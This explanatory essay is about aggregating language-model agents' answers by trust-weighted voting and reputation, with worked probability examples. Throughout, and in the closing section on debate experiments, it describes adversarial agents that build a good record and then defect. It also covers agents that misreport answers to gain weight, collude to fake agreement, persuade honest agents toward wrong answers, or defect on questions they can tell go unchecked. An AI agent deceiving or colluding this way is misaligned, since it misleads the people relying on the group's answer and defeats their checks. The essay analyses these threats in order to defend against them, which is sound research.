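# Weighting language-model agents by credibility and reputation in debate and voting

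## Debate, voting and unequal votes

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a task and return an answer, usually with reasons. Several agents given the same question often return different answers, either because they run on different models or because a model's output is partly random. Getting a single answer then requires a rule for combining them. In a majority vote, every agent's vote counts equally and the answer with the most votes wins. In a weighted vote, each vote counts in proportion to the agent's trust score, a number that estimates how reliable the agent is. A trust score based on an agent's behaviour on earlier tasks is called a reputation.

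In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members, and around 1980 economists and political scientists worked out the best weights for voters of unequal accuracy. Their results assume that each voter's accuracy stays constant. An agent can deliberately violate this assumption by answering well until it has a high trust score and then giving wrong answers. This build-then-defect attack is the main reason to doubt that agents with good records should get extra votes.

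### Propose, debate, decide

In multi-agent debate, the agents see each other's answers before the vote. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reputation system for such debates, divides the procedure into three phases. In the propose phase, each agent answers alone. In the debate phase, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own, over one or more rounds. In the decide phase, a rule turns the final answers into one output.

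In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write the same thing as a recursion. Agent i gives a first answer yᵢ,₀. In round t it reads its own and its neighbours' answers from round t−1 and produces yᵢ,ₜ. Its neighbours may be all or some of the group. After T rounds, a voting function picks the winner from the N agents' final answers. With T = 0, the agents vote without debating. Using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Choi and colleagues measured an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 77% for the vote alone, 74% for the best form of debate and 72% for a single agent. The decide phase therefore deserves at least as much attention as the debate.

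Designers have filled that phase in several ways. Some count votes equally. Some hand the answers to a judge, a model outside the group that rates them or picks one. Others weight each answer by the confidence attached to it, or each agent by its past performance. For the two voting rules, let aᵢ be agent i's final answer and let 1{aᵢ = s} equal 1 if agent i answered s and 0 otherwise. The majority vote returns the answer s with the largest

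Σᵢ 1{aᵢ = s}

and the weighted vote returns the answer with the largest

Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{aᵢ = s}

where wᵢ is agent i's weight. Equal weights turn the second rule back into the first.

### Condorcet's theorem

Take an odd number N of voters and a question with two possible answers, each equally likely beforehand to be the right one. Every voter is right with probability p, and the voters err independently. The majority is then right with probability

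P_N = Σ C(N, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. If p is above one half, P_N rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half it sinks towards 0, so a large group of poor voters is worse than a small one. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% together, and seven reach 71.0%. Nor do the voters have to be equally good: Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report a generalisation in which an average accuracy above one half is enough for a large group.

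Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires that one voter's error on a question give no information about whether another voter also erred. Language models trained on similar data fail this condition, and the loss can be large. By a formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N votes with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, so ten agents at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) suggests sorting voters into blocs whose members err together, letting each bloc form one judgement, and weighting the blocs as if they were single voters. For language models, the obvious bloc is a clone group, a set of agents that run on the same underlying model.

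### The best weights for independent voters

Equal votes stop being the best rule once voters differ in accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved what should replace them, and Lloyd Shapley reached the same theorem independently. (Engineers working on pattern recognition had it earlier still.) For independent voters and two equally likely answers, the most accurate rule of any kind is a weighted vote with

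wᵢ = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

which is the logarithm of the odds that voter i is right.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A "yes" from agent i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, so a "yes" multiplies the odds on yes by that factor and a "no" divides them by it. Because the errors are independent, the factors multiply, and because the two answers start out equally likely, the product is the final odds on yes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, with a plus sign for each yes and a minus sign for each no. The sum is positive exactly when yes is the more probable answer. The weighted vote therefore picks the more probable answer for every possible split of the group, so no other rule can be right more often.

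An agent that is right half the time gets weight zero. An agent that is right 20% of the time gets −1.39, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. An agent known to be unreliable therefore does the group no harm. Each weight depends only on the agent's own accuracy, and Shapley and Grofman stress that a voter can keep the same weight in any group, which is roughly what a portable reputation for software agents would require.

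A voter's influence depends on the other voters' weights as well as its own. In a group with accuracies 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third voter outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to let that voter decide alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is correct 71.9% of the time. In a group with two strong voters and three weaker ones (accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6), Shapley and Grofman compute an accuracy of 92.7% for the weighted vote, compared with 90.0% for one strong voter deciding alone and 87.7% for a simple majority. The two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the three weaker voters break the tie when they disagree.

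Many benchmark questions have more than two options. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the result to K options by shuffling the labels at random, which spreads each agent's errors evenly over the wrong options. The optimal weight for an agent with accuracy pᵢ is then ln((K − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). They simulated four independent agents with accuracies 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two options, the majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best agent alone 90.3%, and the optimally weighted vote 91.4%. With ten options, the majority vote was right 95.5% of the time and weighting added only 1.3 points, because independent agents that err rarely choose the same wrong option. When all the agents are equally accurate, the majority vote is optimal.

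All of these figures assume that the agents' accuracies are known. If they have to be estimated, an agent whose only answer so far was correct gets an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. For short records, they instead use the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This weight is bounded, so it cannot make full use of a single outstanding expert, but the bound also limits the influence of a possible defector.

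### One strong agent among four weak ones

Consider five independent agents answering yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and the other four 60% of the time.

A majority vote needs three correct answers. If the strong agent is right, at least two of the four weak agents must also be right, which happens with probability 0.821. If the strong agent is wrong, at least three of the four weak agents must be right, which happens with probability 0.475. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

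The optimal weights are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the strong agent and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each weak one. The four weak agents' weights sum to about 1.62, so the strong agent outvotes them even when they all agree. The group is therefore right 90% of the time, more than 11 points better than under majority vote. Any agent with accuracy above 83.5% would also outvote four agents at 60%.

If the strong agent votes for the wrong answer every time but keeps the weight it has earned, the weighted vote is never right. The majority vote is right when at least three of the other four agents are, which happens 47.5% of the time. Weights raise accuracy by concentrating influence, which a defecting agent can exploit.

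Intermediate weights are possible too. The table counts each weak agent as 1 and settles ties by a coin toss.

| Weight of the strong agent | Group accuracy, all agents honest | Group accuracy, strong agent always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 78.6% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 83.8% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 13.0% |
| 5.4 (optimal weight) | 90.0% | 0% |

Raising the strong agent's weight from 3 to 5.4 adds one point of accuracy but removes the group's last protection against that agent's errors. A designer with any doubt about the strong agent should set its weight below the optimum.

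Suppose the strong agent defects on a fraction d of the questions and its weight never changes. The weighted vote is then right with probability 0.9(1 − d), and the equal-weight majority vote with probability 0.786(1 − d) + 0.475d. The two are equal at d ≈ 0.19, so equal votes give more right answers only if the strong agent defects on more than about one question in five. This comparison treats all questions as equally important, but an attacker who can choose when to defect will do so on the questions that matter most.

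The example is a hard case for weighting because only one agent is strong. In Shapley and Grofman's group, which has two agents with accuracy 0.9, the defection of one lowers the weighted vote's accuracy from 92.7% to 58.3% and the majority vote's from 87.7% to 60.5%. The two rules end up with similar accuracy because the other strong agent's vote can offset the defector's.

Several defectors with moderately good records can do the same damage as one with an excellent record. Zhang and colleagues describe ten agents looking for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three malicious agents with high reputations answer (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if the three together carry more weight than the seven. If agents choose only between those two answers, votes are weighted by the log-odds of past accuracy, and the honest agents have each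 been right 60% of the time, the three need past accuracies of only a little over 72% each to win.

The damage in all these cases comes from an outdated weight. If the strong agent's weight were updated once it turned adversarial, the weight would be large and negative, and its votes would help the group by counting against the answers it chose. A scheme's performance therefore depends on how, and how quickly, it tracks its agents' behavior.

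### What a reputation scheme needs

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), writing about online trade between strangers, defined a reputation system as one that "collects, distributes, and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior". A scheme for weighting agents needs four parts:

- lasting identities, so that today's answer attaches to the agent that earned yesterday's score, and an agent with a bad record cannot simply return under a new name;
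- feedback after each task, which may be the true answer, a judge's rating or the agent's agreement with the others;
- an update rule that turns the feedback into a new trust score;
- a way to combine answers that uses the scores.

An attacker can target any of the four, and a sound update rule is of little use if the feedback it uses is easy to fake.

Weights can be applied in the final vote, as in every calculation above, or in the debate, where a trust score can change how much an agent's answer influences the other agents before anyone votes. In a simple model of debate by Choi and colleagues, each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer, answers at random in proportion to the points, and adds one point for each answer it reads. Suppose an agent holds 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. Its tally becomes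 6 to 4, so its belief in the right answer stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that, in this model, debate alone leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Accuracy improved when they changed the updates so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones.

A trust weight is meant to produce that pull without knowing which answers are correct. It works if the trusted agents are right. If one of the two wrong answers in the example came from a trusted agent whose answer counts for 5 points, the right answer would trail 6 to 8, and the reader's belief in it would drop to 43%.

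Counting votes equally does not prevent this kind of influence. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members each copy one opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise think for themselves, in which case they are right 60% of the time. About 68% of the votes are right when the leader is right, but only 48% are when the leader is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. The group is therefore right only as often as its leader, 60% of the time, and gains nothing from its size. If the leader is a persuasive adversary, an agent that argues for a wrong answer to change the others' answers, a group with 60% individual accuracy will nearly always be wrong once its members copy the leader more than about one time in six.

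## Learning weights from revealed answers and from agreement

The optimal weights in the previous section depend on each agent's accuracy, which a designer seldom knows in advance and has to learn from feedback. The best feedback is the true answer, revealed after each task. A forecaster gets it when the event happens, and a programmer gets something close to it when the tests run. If nobody ever learns the true answer, the designer has to rely on the agents' agreement with one another, which is much easier to fake.

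### Halving the weights of agents that err

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives a rule that needs no estimate of the agents' accuracy. Every agent starts with weight 1, and on each question the group returns the answer with the larger total weight. Once the true answer is known, the rule multiplies each wrong agent's weight by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. With β = ½, an agent that has been wrong m times has weight (½)ᵐ.

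A lower β penalizes errors more heavily. At β = 0, a single error removes an agent permanently. If one of ten agents never errs, the group then makes at most three mistakes, because each group mistake removes at least half of the agents still voting. But if every agent errs at least once, no agents are left to vote, a problem that any β above zero avoids.

Let n be the number of agents, m the number of errors the best agent makes, and M the number the group makes. For β = ½, Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves that

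M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at n. Whenever the group errs, at least half of the total weight was behind wrong answers. The update halves that part, so W loses at least a quarter of its value, and after M group errors it is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. But the best agent still has weight (1/2)ᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller than one agent's weight. Hence

(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n (3/4)ᴹ,

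and taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3), where 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41. The same argument works with more than two options, since a wrong answer that wins the vote leaves the right answer with at most half of the total weight.

If the best of ten agents errs five times, the group errs at most 2.41 × (5 + log₂ 10) ≈ 20 times, however many questions it answers and however bad the other nine agents are. If instead five of the ten err at most five times each, Littlestone and Warmuth's version for subgroups replaces log₂ 10 with log₂(10/5), which lowers the bound to 14. A plain majority vote has no such guarantee. Charikar points out that it can be wrong on every question even when one agent is always right.

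The proof uses no probabilities. It allows the agents' accuracies to change and their errors to be correlated in any way, so it doesn't need the two assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weights. Littlestone and Warmuth's bounds hold for the worst possible sequence, even if an adversary chooses every answer of every agent, so they also cover a build-then-defect attack. If some agent makes only five errors, the group makes at most 20, no matter when the attacker defects or how good its record was before then.

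The bound is loose, though. In a ten-question example in Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts*, three agents make four, three and six errors. The weighted group makes five errors, where the bound allows eleven, and equal votes would have led to only four (on questions 2, 3, 4 and 10). The factor of 2.41 matters more over longer runs. If the best of ten agents errs on 100 questions out of 1,000, the bound allows the group 249 errors, so the group could be only 75% accurate even though its best member is 90% accurate.

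Part of that gap arises because the vote is predictable. An adversary that knows the weights can split them almost evenly, with slightly more on the wrong side, so that the group errs every time. If the group instead draws one agent at random, in proportion to weight, and returns its answer, an almost even split causes an error only about half the time. Charikar shows that the expected number of errors is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln n if each error halves an agent's weight, and at most 1.15m + 4 ln n if each error reduces it by only a quarter. In the example with 100 errors, these bounds are about 143 and 124.

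### What the bound leaves out

The rule requires the correct answer after every question. If a designer checks only some of the answers, the bound covers only the errors on those, and an attacker that can tell which questions will go unchecked can deliberately answer them wrong without losing weight.

The bound also counts all errors equally, so the 20 it allows could include both a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong account. It is easy to scale the penalty to the harm, but the agent loses weight only after the harm is done. This does little to deter an agent that defects only once, on a question where defecting is worthwhile, because it has little use for its weight afterwards.

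The bound is also less useful after a debate, because it compares the group with its best agent, and that agent has read the others' arguments before giving its final answer. If a persuasive adversary talks every honest agent into the same wrong answers, then m is large for all of them, and the group does badly even though the bound holds. The designer could instead apply the rule to the answers from the propose phase, which agents give before reading each other's arguments. The group would then be compared with an agent that the debate hasn't influenced, but it would lose any corrections the debate would have made.

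Even among honest agents, "as good as the best agent" can be a low standard. Weights that shrink exponentially soon concentrate on whichever agent is ahead. If each error halves an agent's weight, then after 100 questions an agent with 90% accuracy outweighs one with 60% accuracy by a factor of about 2³⁰. This does no harm in a group with one strong member, which should decide alone anyway. But the seven agents from the previous section are independent and each right 60% of the time, and their majority is right 71% of the time. Under repeated halving, small differences in luck add up until one agent outweighs the other six combined, and the group's accuracy drifts back towards 60%. Much milder penalties slow the drift. The algorithm therefore protects against the worst case but makes a group of roughly equal, honest agents less accurate.

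### When reliability changes

An agent's weight under the halving rule reflects its whole history, so an agent with a large lead loses it slowly. Suppose nine honest agents have each erred 20 times when a tenth, with a spotless record, starts to defect. The tenth can outvote the other nine on 17 questions in a row, even if all nine answer correctly each time. The bound still holds, but it is large here because every honest agent has erred so often.

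The remedy is to limit how far apart the weights can get. Littlestone and Warmuth already had a variant that stops reducing a weight once it falls below a set share of the total. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed the approach into algorithms that follow the best agent as it changes. The best-known of them, Fixed-Share, appears in a compact form in lecture notes by Abernethy and Saint Croix (2013), *Fixed Share Forecaster*. After the usual penalty, the rule divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1, and then taxes and redistributes them:

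wᵢ ← (1 − α) wᵢ + α/n

for some small α. No agent's share ever falls below α/n, so a good agent that everyone had written off can recover quickly. With ten agents, halving and α = 1%, the defector in the example can carry at most six questions in a row instead of 17, and a longer clean record would not buy it a seventh.

Herbster and Warmuth also use a better benchmark, comparing the algorithm with the best agent in each stretch of questions, wherever the stretches begin and end. For k changes of best agent over ℓ questions, the additional loss is of order k log n + k log(ℓ/k). A single build-then-defect attack usually means one change, from the attacker to the best honest agent, so k = 1. Abernethy and Saint Croix calculate that the guarantee is almost as good as if the group had known the changes in advance and restarted its weights at each one.

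The floor also protects defectors. An agent caught lying keeps at least α/n of the total weight and can rebuild its share by behaving well, while a reliable agent gives up some of its weight on every question. A larger α shortens the attack, but it raises the defector's minimum share and takes more weight from reliable agents.

### Agents that misreport to gain weight

So far, the agents could give any answers, but their answers did not depend on the weights. An agent that knows the weighting rule may choose its answers to increase its next weight. This matters in practice for language-model agents once a developer earns more when its agent has more influence.

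Roughgarden and Schrijvers, in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who report a probability and want to maximise their credibility. Their motivating example is pollsters rated by the website FiveThirtyEight. Suppose the rule multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η|p − r|, where p is the reported probability of a yes, r is 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no, and η sets the size of the penalty. An expert who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48η for reporting 0.6, but only 0.40η for reporting 1. Because exaggerating lowers the expected penalty, every expert who believes either outcome is even slightly more likely will report 0 or 1.

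Squaring the difference removes the incentive. The expected penalty for the honest report of 0.6 is now 0.24η, while the penalty for reporting 1 is still 0.40η. Penalties under which the honest report is always best are called proper scoring rules. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that this kind of multiplicative weight update rewards honesty exactly when its penalty is a proper scoring rule. They also prove that the result holds under collusion, provided the colluders care about their total expected weight.

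The guarantees depend on how the designer measures the group's own errors. With the absolute difference |p − r|, the standard deterministic algorithm is at most about twice as bad as the best expert when experts are honest, but can be four times as bad when they are selfish. An honesty-inducing rule lowers the worst case to 3.41 times, and a randomised version lowers it to 2.62. With selfish experts, no algorithm in the broad class studied can match the best expert in the long run, though randomised algorithms can when experts are honest. The gaps were smaller in simulations with ten experts whose information came and went. After 200,000 rounds, the honesty-inducing rules were within 0.3% of the best expert's loss, while the standard rule was still 14% worse.

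Those results assume that an expert cares about the size of its weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) objects that influence depends on an expert's share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. An agent that cares about its share can gain by voting for an answer it thinks is probably wrong, even when agents only vote yes or no. For example, under the halving rule, an agent might hold a tenth of the total weight and be 55% sure that the answer is yes, when everyone else is about to vote yes. If it votes yes too, its share stays at 10% whatever the truth. If it votes no, its share becomes 18.2% if the answer is no and 5.3% if it is yes, so its expected share is 11.1%.

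Freeman and colleagues repair this by charging each agent only for the difference between its loss and the group's. If πᵢ is agent i's share, ℓᵢ its loss (from 0 to 1) and ℓ̄ the average loss weighted by share, the update is

πᵢ ← πᵢ (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)).

The shares always sum to 1, so they don't need rescaling. In the example, voting no now raises the agent's share if no is correct and lowers it by the same amount if not, so the agent expects to gain only if it thinks no is more likely. With a proper loss, honest reporting is best for any agent that looks only one step ahead, and over T questions the group's expected loss exceeds the best agent's by at most 2√(T ln n). For ten agents and 1,000 questions, that bound is 96, where the maximum loss on one question is 1. On forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the rule did almost as well as a standard algorithm that gives no incentive for honesty.

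These guarantees don't cover an attacker that builds up weight and then defects. They give an agent a reason to be honest if its goal is to gain weight, but this attacker wants weight only to use it when it defects. Even agents that do want weight are hard to handle when they plan more than one step ahead. For those agents, Freeman and colleagues have a truthful algorithm whose excess loss per question shrank in simulations, but they have no proof that it always will.

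### The Beta reputation rule

Online marketplaces needed something simpler, a score that a stranger could read as a probability. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count the good outcomes r and the bad outcomes s in an agent's record and set its trust score to

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The rule initially treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating on the agent's record with Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution over its accuracy, and the score is the mean of that distribution. An agent without a record scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues still used this scoring rule in 2026 as one of the baselines for MiniRep.

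The added 1 and 2 solve a problem from the previous section, where a single correct answer gave an agent an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Under the Beta rule, that agent's score is 2/3. The log-odds formula then gives it a weight of ln((r + 1)/(s + 1)), which is 0.69 after one correct answer and 4.6 after a hundred without an error. Because weights grow slowly with the record, several moderately good agents can still outvote an excellent one, which soon becomes impossible under the halving rule.

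The formula works with any kind of feedback, including fractional feedback, so a half-satisfactory answer adds 0.5 to each count. Jøsang and Ismail also let feedback on valuable transactions count for more. This makes it harder for an agent to build its reputation on trivial tasks, but only if someone can tell in advance which tasks are trivial.

As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) note, the model assumes a fixed probability of success for each agent, which is exactly what a defector violates. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ, which multiplies both old counts before each new outcome comes in. At λ = 0.9 even an endless perfect record counts as only ten good outcomes and scores 0.92, and seven bad outcomes in a row take it below 0.5. Without forgetting, an agent with 100 good outcomes still scores 0.93 after the same seven. (DynaTrust, a later system for language-model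 agents, makes the two counts asymmetric instead.)

Jøsang and Ismail knew of a real build-then-defect attack in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer withdrew only at the last moment. Two of the men had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from rating each other favourably. The mutual praise took none of the effort that honest sales require, which is the basic problem with feedback from other agents.

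### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Agents' accuracy can be estimated even without seeing a true answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied medical records in which several observers note the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the correct entry. They estimated each observer's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the observers. Why this works is easiest to see with three agents and yes-or-no questions.

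Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and let both answers be equally likely to be true. Suppose the agents err independently and are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. For an agent with accuracy p, the correlation between its answer and the truth is 2p − 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody can observe these. But the correlation between two agents' answers is the product of their correlations with the truth, and that is observable:

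- agents 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 (they agree on 74% of questions);
- agents 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 (66%);
- agents 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (62%).

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except agent 1's own term, squared:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The square root is 0.8, so 2p − 1 = 0.8 and p = 0.9. The same calculation gives the other two accuracies. Two agents would not be enough, because there would be only one correlation and two unknown accuracies.

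The estimated accuracies give log-odds weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The second and third agents together just outweigh the first, so the weighted vote always gives the same decision as a simple majority vote. This is the best rule for this group and is right 90.2% of the time.

These estimates are also noisy. On 100 shared questions, the measured correlation between agents 2 and 3 will typically miss the true 0.24 by about 0.1. A measured value of 0.34 would lower agent 1's estimated accuracy to 0.84, while 0.14 would push it above 1, which is impossible. A group needs many hundreds of questions in common before such estimates are useful.

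For larger groups and more options, Dawid and Skene's method alternates between two steps, described in the documentation of *crowdkit*, Toloka's software library for combining crowd workers' labels. The first step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible answer to each question. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each worker's error rates, including which wrong answers the worker tends to give for each right one. The method usually starts from a majority vote. Repeating the steps raises the likelihood of the observed answers until it stops changing much.

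Agreement alone can't establish whether the agents are better or worse than chance, because the square root of 0.64 is also −0.8. Agents with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same three correlations as agents with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The designer therefore has to assume that most of the agents are better than chance. If a persuasive adversary has pushed most of them below chance, the estimates are reversed, and the log-odds formula gives the remaining honest agents negative weights, so their votes for the right answer count against it. A plain majority vote would also be wrong in that case, but it would still count those votes in the right answer's favor.

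A few known answers are enough to decide between the two readings. If all three agents get one question with a known answer right, that favours the first reading over the second by 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1.

Collusion is harder to repair because it violates the assumption that errors are independent. Let agents 1 and 2 always give the same answer, and let c be the correlation of each with agent 3. Agent 1's squared term is then 1 × c / c = 1, so its estimated accuracy is 100%. Because c cancels out, this estimate doesn't depend on how often the colluders are right, as long as c isn't zero. Suppose they are always wrong and agent 3 is honest and right 70% of the time. Then c = −0.4. Under the assumption that most agents are good, the colluders' estimated accuracy is 100%, while agent 3's is 30%, which gives it a negative weight.

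Clone groups can do the same damage without anyone intending it. Suppose two agents run on the same model, are right 70% of the time and are always wrong together, while a third agent on a better model is right 90% of the time. The clones agree with each other on every question and with the better agent on 66% of them, so the method gives the clones an accuracy of 100% and the better agent 66%. Real clones sometimes disagree, so the error is smaller in practice, but it still favors the clones. Treating a clone group as one voter, as Shapley and Grofman's bloc approach would, removes this error. Zhang and colleagues likewise do not count agreement within a clone group as independent support. Neither approach helps against colluders that run on different models. Debate makes the problem worse because agents that have read each other's answers no longer err independently. Any estimate of this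 kind should therefore use the answers from before the debate.

### Weights from deviation in Proof of Quality

A simpler way to use agreement is to raise an agent's weight when its judgments are close to the group's and lower it when they are far away. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. In the networks they consider, strangers' computers run language models for payment, and other participants, called evaluators, score each output from 0 to 10. The evaluators are the agents that carry weights. Their scores are combined into a consensus, which determines what the model's operator earns.

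Let d be the distance between an evaluator's score and the consensus, divided by 10. After each round the evaluator's weight w changes to

w × (1 + λ(0.5 − d)),

within a fixed minimum and maximum, where λ is now a learning rate. The midpoint of 0.5 is very generous. An evaluator that gives a 8.5 to an output with a consensus score of 4 is off by 4.5 points and still gains weight.

Tian and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 outputs from five small open models, which had answered 200 reading-comprehension questions and summarised 200 news articles. Five small scoring models acted as evaluators, with three drawn at random in each of 5,000 simulated rounds. The researchers used the number of words an output shared with a reference answer as a stand-in for the truth. Three evaluators tracked this measure well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.75. Another had a correlation of −0.49, so it tended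 to prefer the worse outputs, but its average deviation from the consensus was only 0.21, against 0.09 to 0.10 for the other four. All five deviations were far below the midpoint, and all five evaluators typically gained weight. A midpoint of 0.15 would have separated the evaluator with the negative correlation from the others.

They simulated four attacks on the scores: random noise, inflating every score, deflating every score, and occasional large shifts in a random direction. The table shows how much the average payment to model operators changed when 80% of the evaluators were malicious. The trimmed mean and the median share a column because, with three evaluators, discarding the highest and lowest scores leaves only the median.

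| Attack | Plain mean | Median or trimmed mean | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large shifts | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Deflated scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Inflated scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trust weights made almost no difference. With four of the five evaluators malicious, no rule based on consensus could have resisted a coordinated push in one direction, and the median did slightly worse than the mean because the median score nearly always came from an attacker. The weights didn't help against noise either, although the median at least halved the damage there without keeping any record. With no attack, the median of all five evaluators correlated with the reference measure at 0.75, about the same as the best single evaluator, while the mean correlated at 0.58.

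Tian and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, small deviations push nearly every weight to the maximum, so the weighted mean becomes a plain mean again. Second, the rule measures deviation from a consensus that the weights help to form, so evaluators that pull the consensus towards their own scores look reliable. Better calibration could fix the first problem but not the second, which is another form of the colluders' perfect record. None of the four attacks tested was a build-then-defect attack, in which an evaluator first earns trust and then exploits it. Under this rule an attacker wouldn't need to earn trust first, since an evaluator can bias every score by up to 4 points, stay within 5 points of the consensus, and gain weight while doing so.

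As a remedy, they suggest mixing in occasional anchor tasks with stronger supervision. Known answers would directly expose a backward evaluator, and colluders would lose their perfect record the first time they agreed on a wrong answer to an anchor task. This works only if the agents cannot tell the anchor tasks from the rest.

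## Plain majority vote against a persuasive agent

A plain majority vote doesn't track agents' past behavior, so no agent can earn extra weight and then abuse it. An agent can gain more influence than its single vote only by changing how the others vote, and a debate gives it several rounds to try. Trust weights add their own risks, so they are worth using only if they outperform a plain majority when a persuasive agent is trying to sway the others.

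### The cost of one false vote

An adversarial agent can lower the accuracy of a majority vote even if it persuades nobody, because it still casts a wrong vote. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) calculate this effect for three independent agents in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. If all three are honest and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one always votes wrong, both of the others have to be right, so accuracy falls to 0.8² = 64.0% before any debate.

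By the same reasoning, one adversary lowers accuracy less in a larger group, by about 12 points in a group of five (from 94.2% to 81.9%) and by less than 7 in a group of seven (from 96.7% to 90.1%). The loss is also smaller when the honest agents tend to be right on the same questions, because they then outvote the adversary more often. If two honest agents are always right or wrong together, a third that always votes wrong does not lower the group's accuracy. Correlated errors therefore give some protection against a single false vote, although they make a group of honest agents less accurate.

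### One adversary among three agents

Amayuelas and colleagues then measured how much persuasion adds to this loss. They had three copies of the same model answer independently for one round and then debate for two. They gave one copy, the adversary, a wrong answer to defend and reminded it of that answer in every round so that the others would not persuade it to switch. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and a task on US Supreme Court cases. They ran every experiment five times.

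They tracked the accuracy of the majority vote, with the adversary's vote included, and the adversary's agreement, the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary. Accuracy alone could fall because honest agents confuse each other, and agreement alone could rise because the adversary gives in. When both happen, the honest agents are probably moving to the adversary's answer. The table gives the results for TruthfulQA, from the first round to the last.

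| Model (all three agents) | Majority vote accuracy | Average accuracy of the two honest agents | Agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2% → 21.6% | 55.5% → 28.3% | 22.7% → 62.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 47.8% → 31.2% | 55.2% → 39.3% | 23.5% → 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% → 24.8% | 48.5% → 33.5% | 18.8% → 51.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41.6% → 32.4% | 48.2% → 38.5% | 24.6% → 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% → 60.0% | 66.6% → 65.3% | 33.6% → 23.2% |

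GPT-3.5 lost 25.6 percentage points here and between 20 and 30 on each of the other tests.

The benefit of weighting depends most on the honest agents' own accuracy. Suppose a perfect trust score gave the adversary in the GPT-3.5 group zero weight. If a coin toss settles disagreements between the two remaining agents, the pair is right as often as its average member. In the last round that is 28.3% of the time, less than 7 points better than that round's majority vote. A plain majority vote on the first-round answers, with the adversary's vote included, is right 47.2% of the time. Voting before the debate therefore improves accuracy far more than identifying the adversary afterwards. Excluding the adversary from the first-round vote would give 55.5%.

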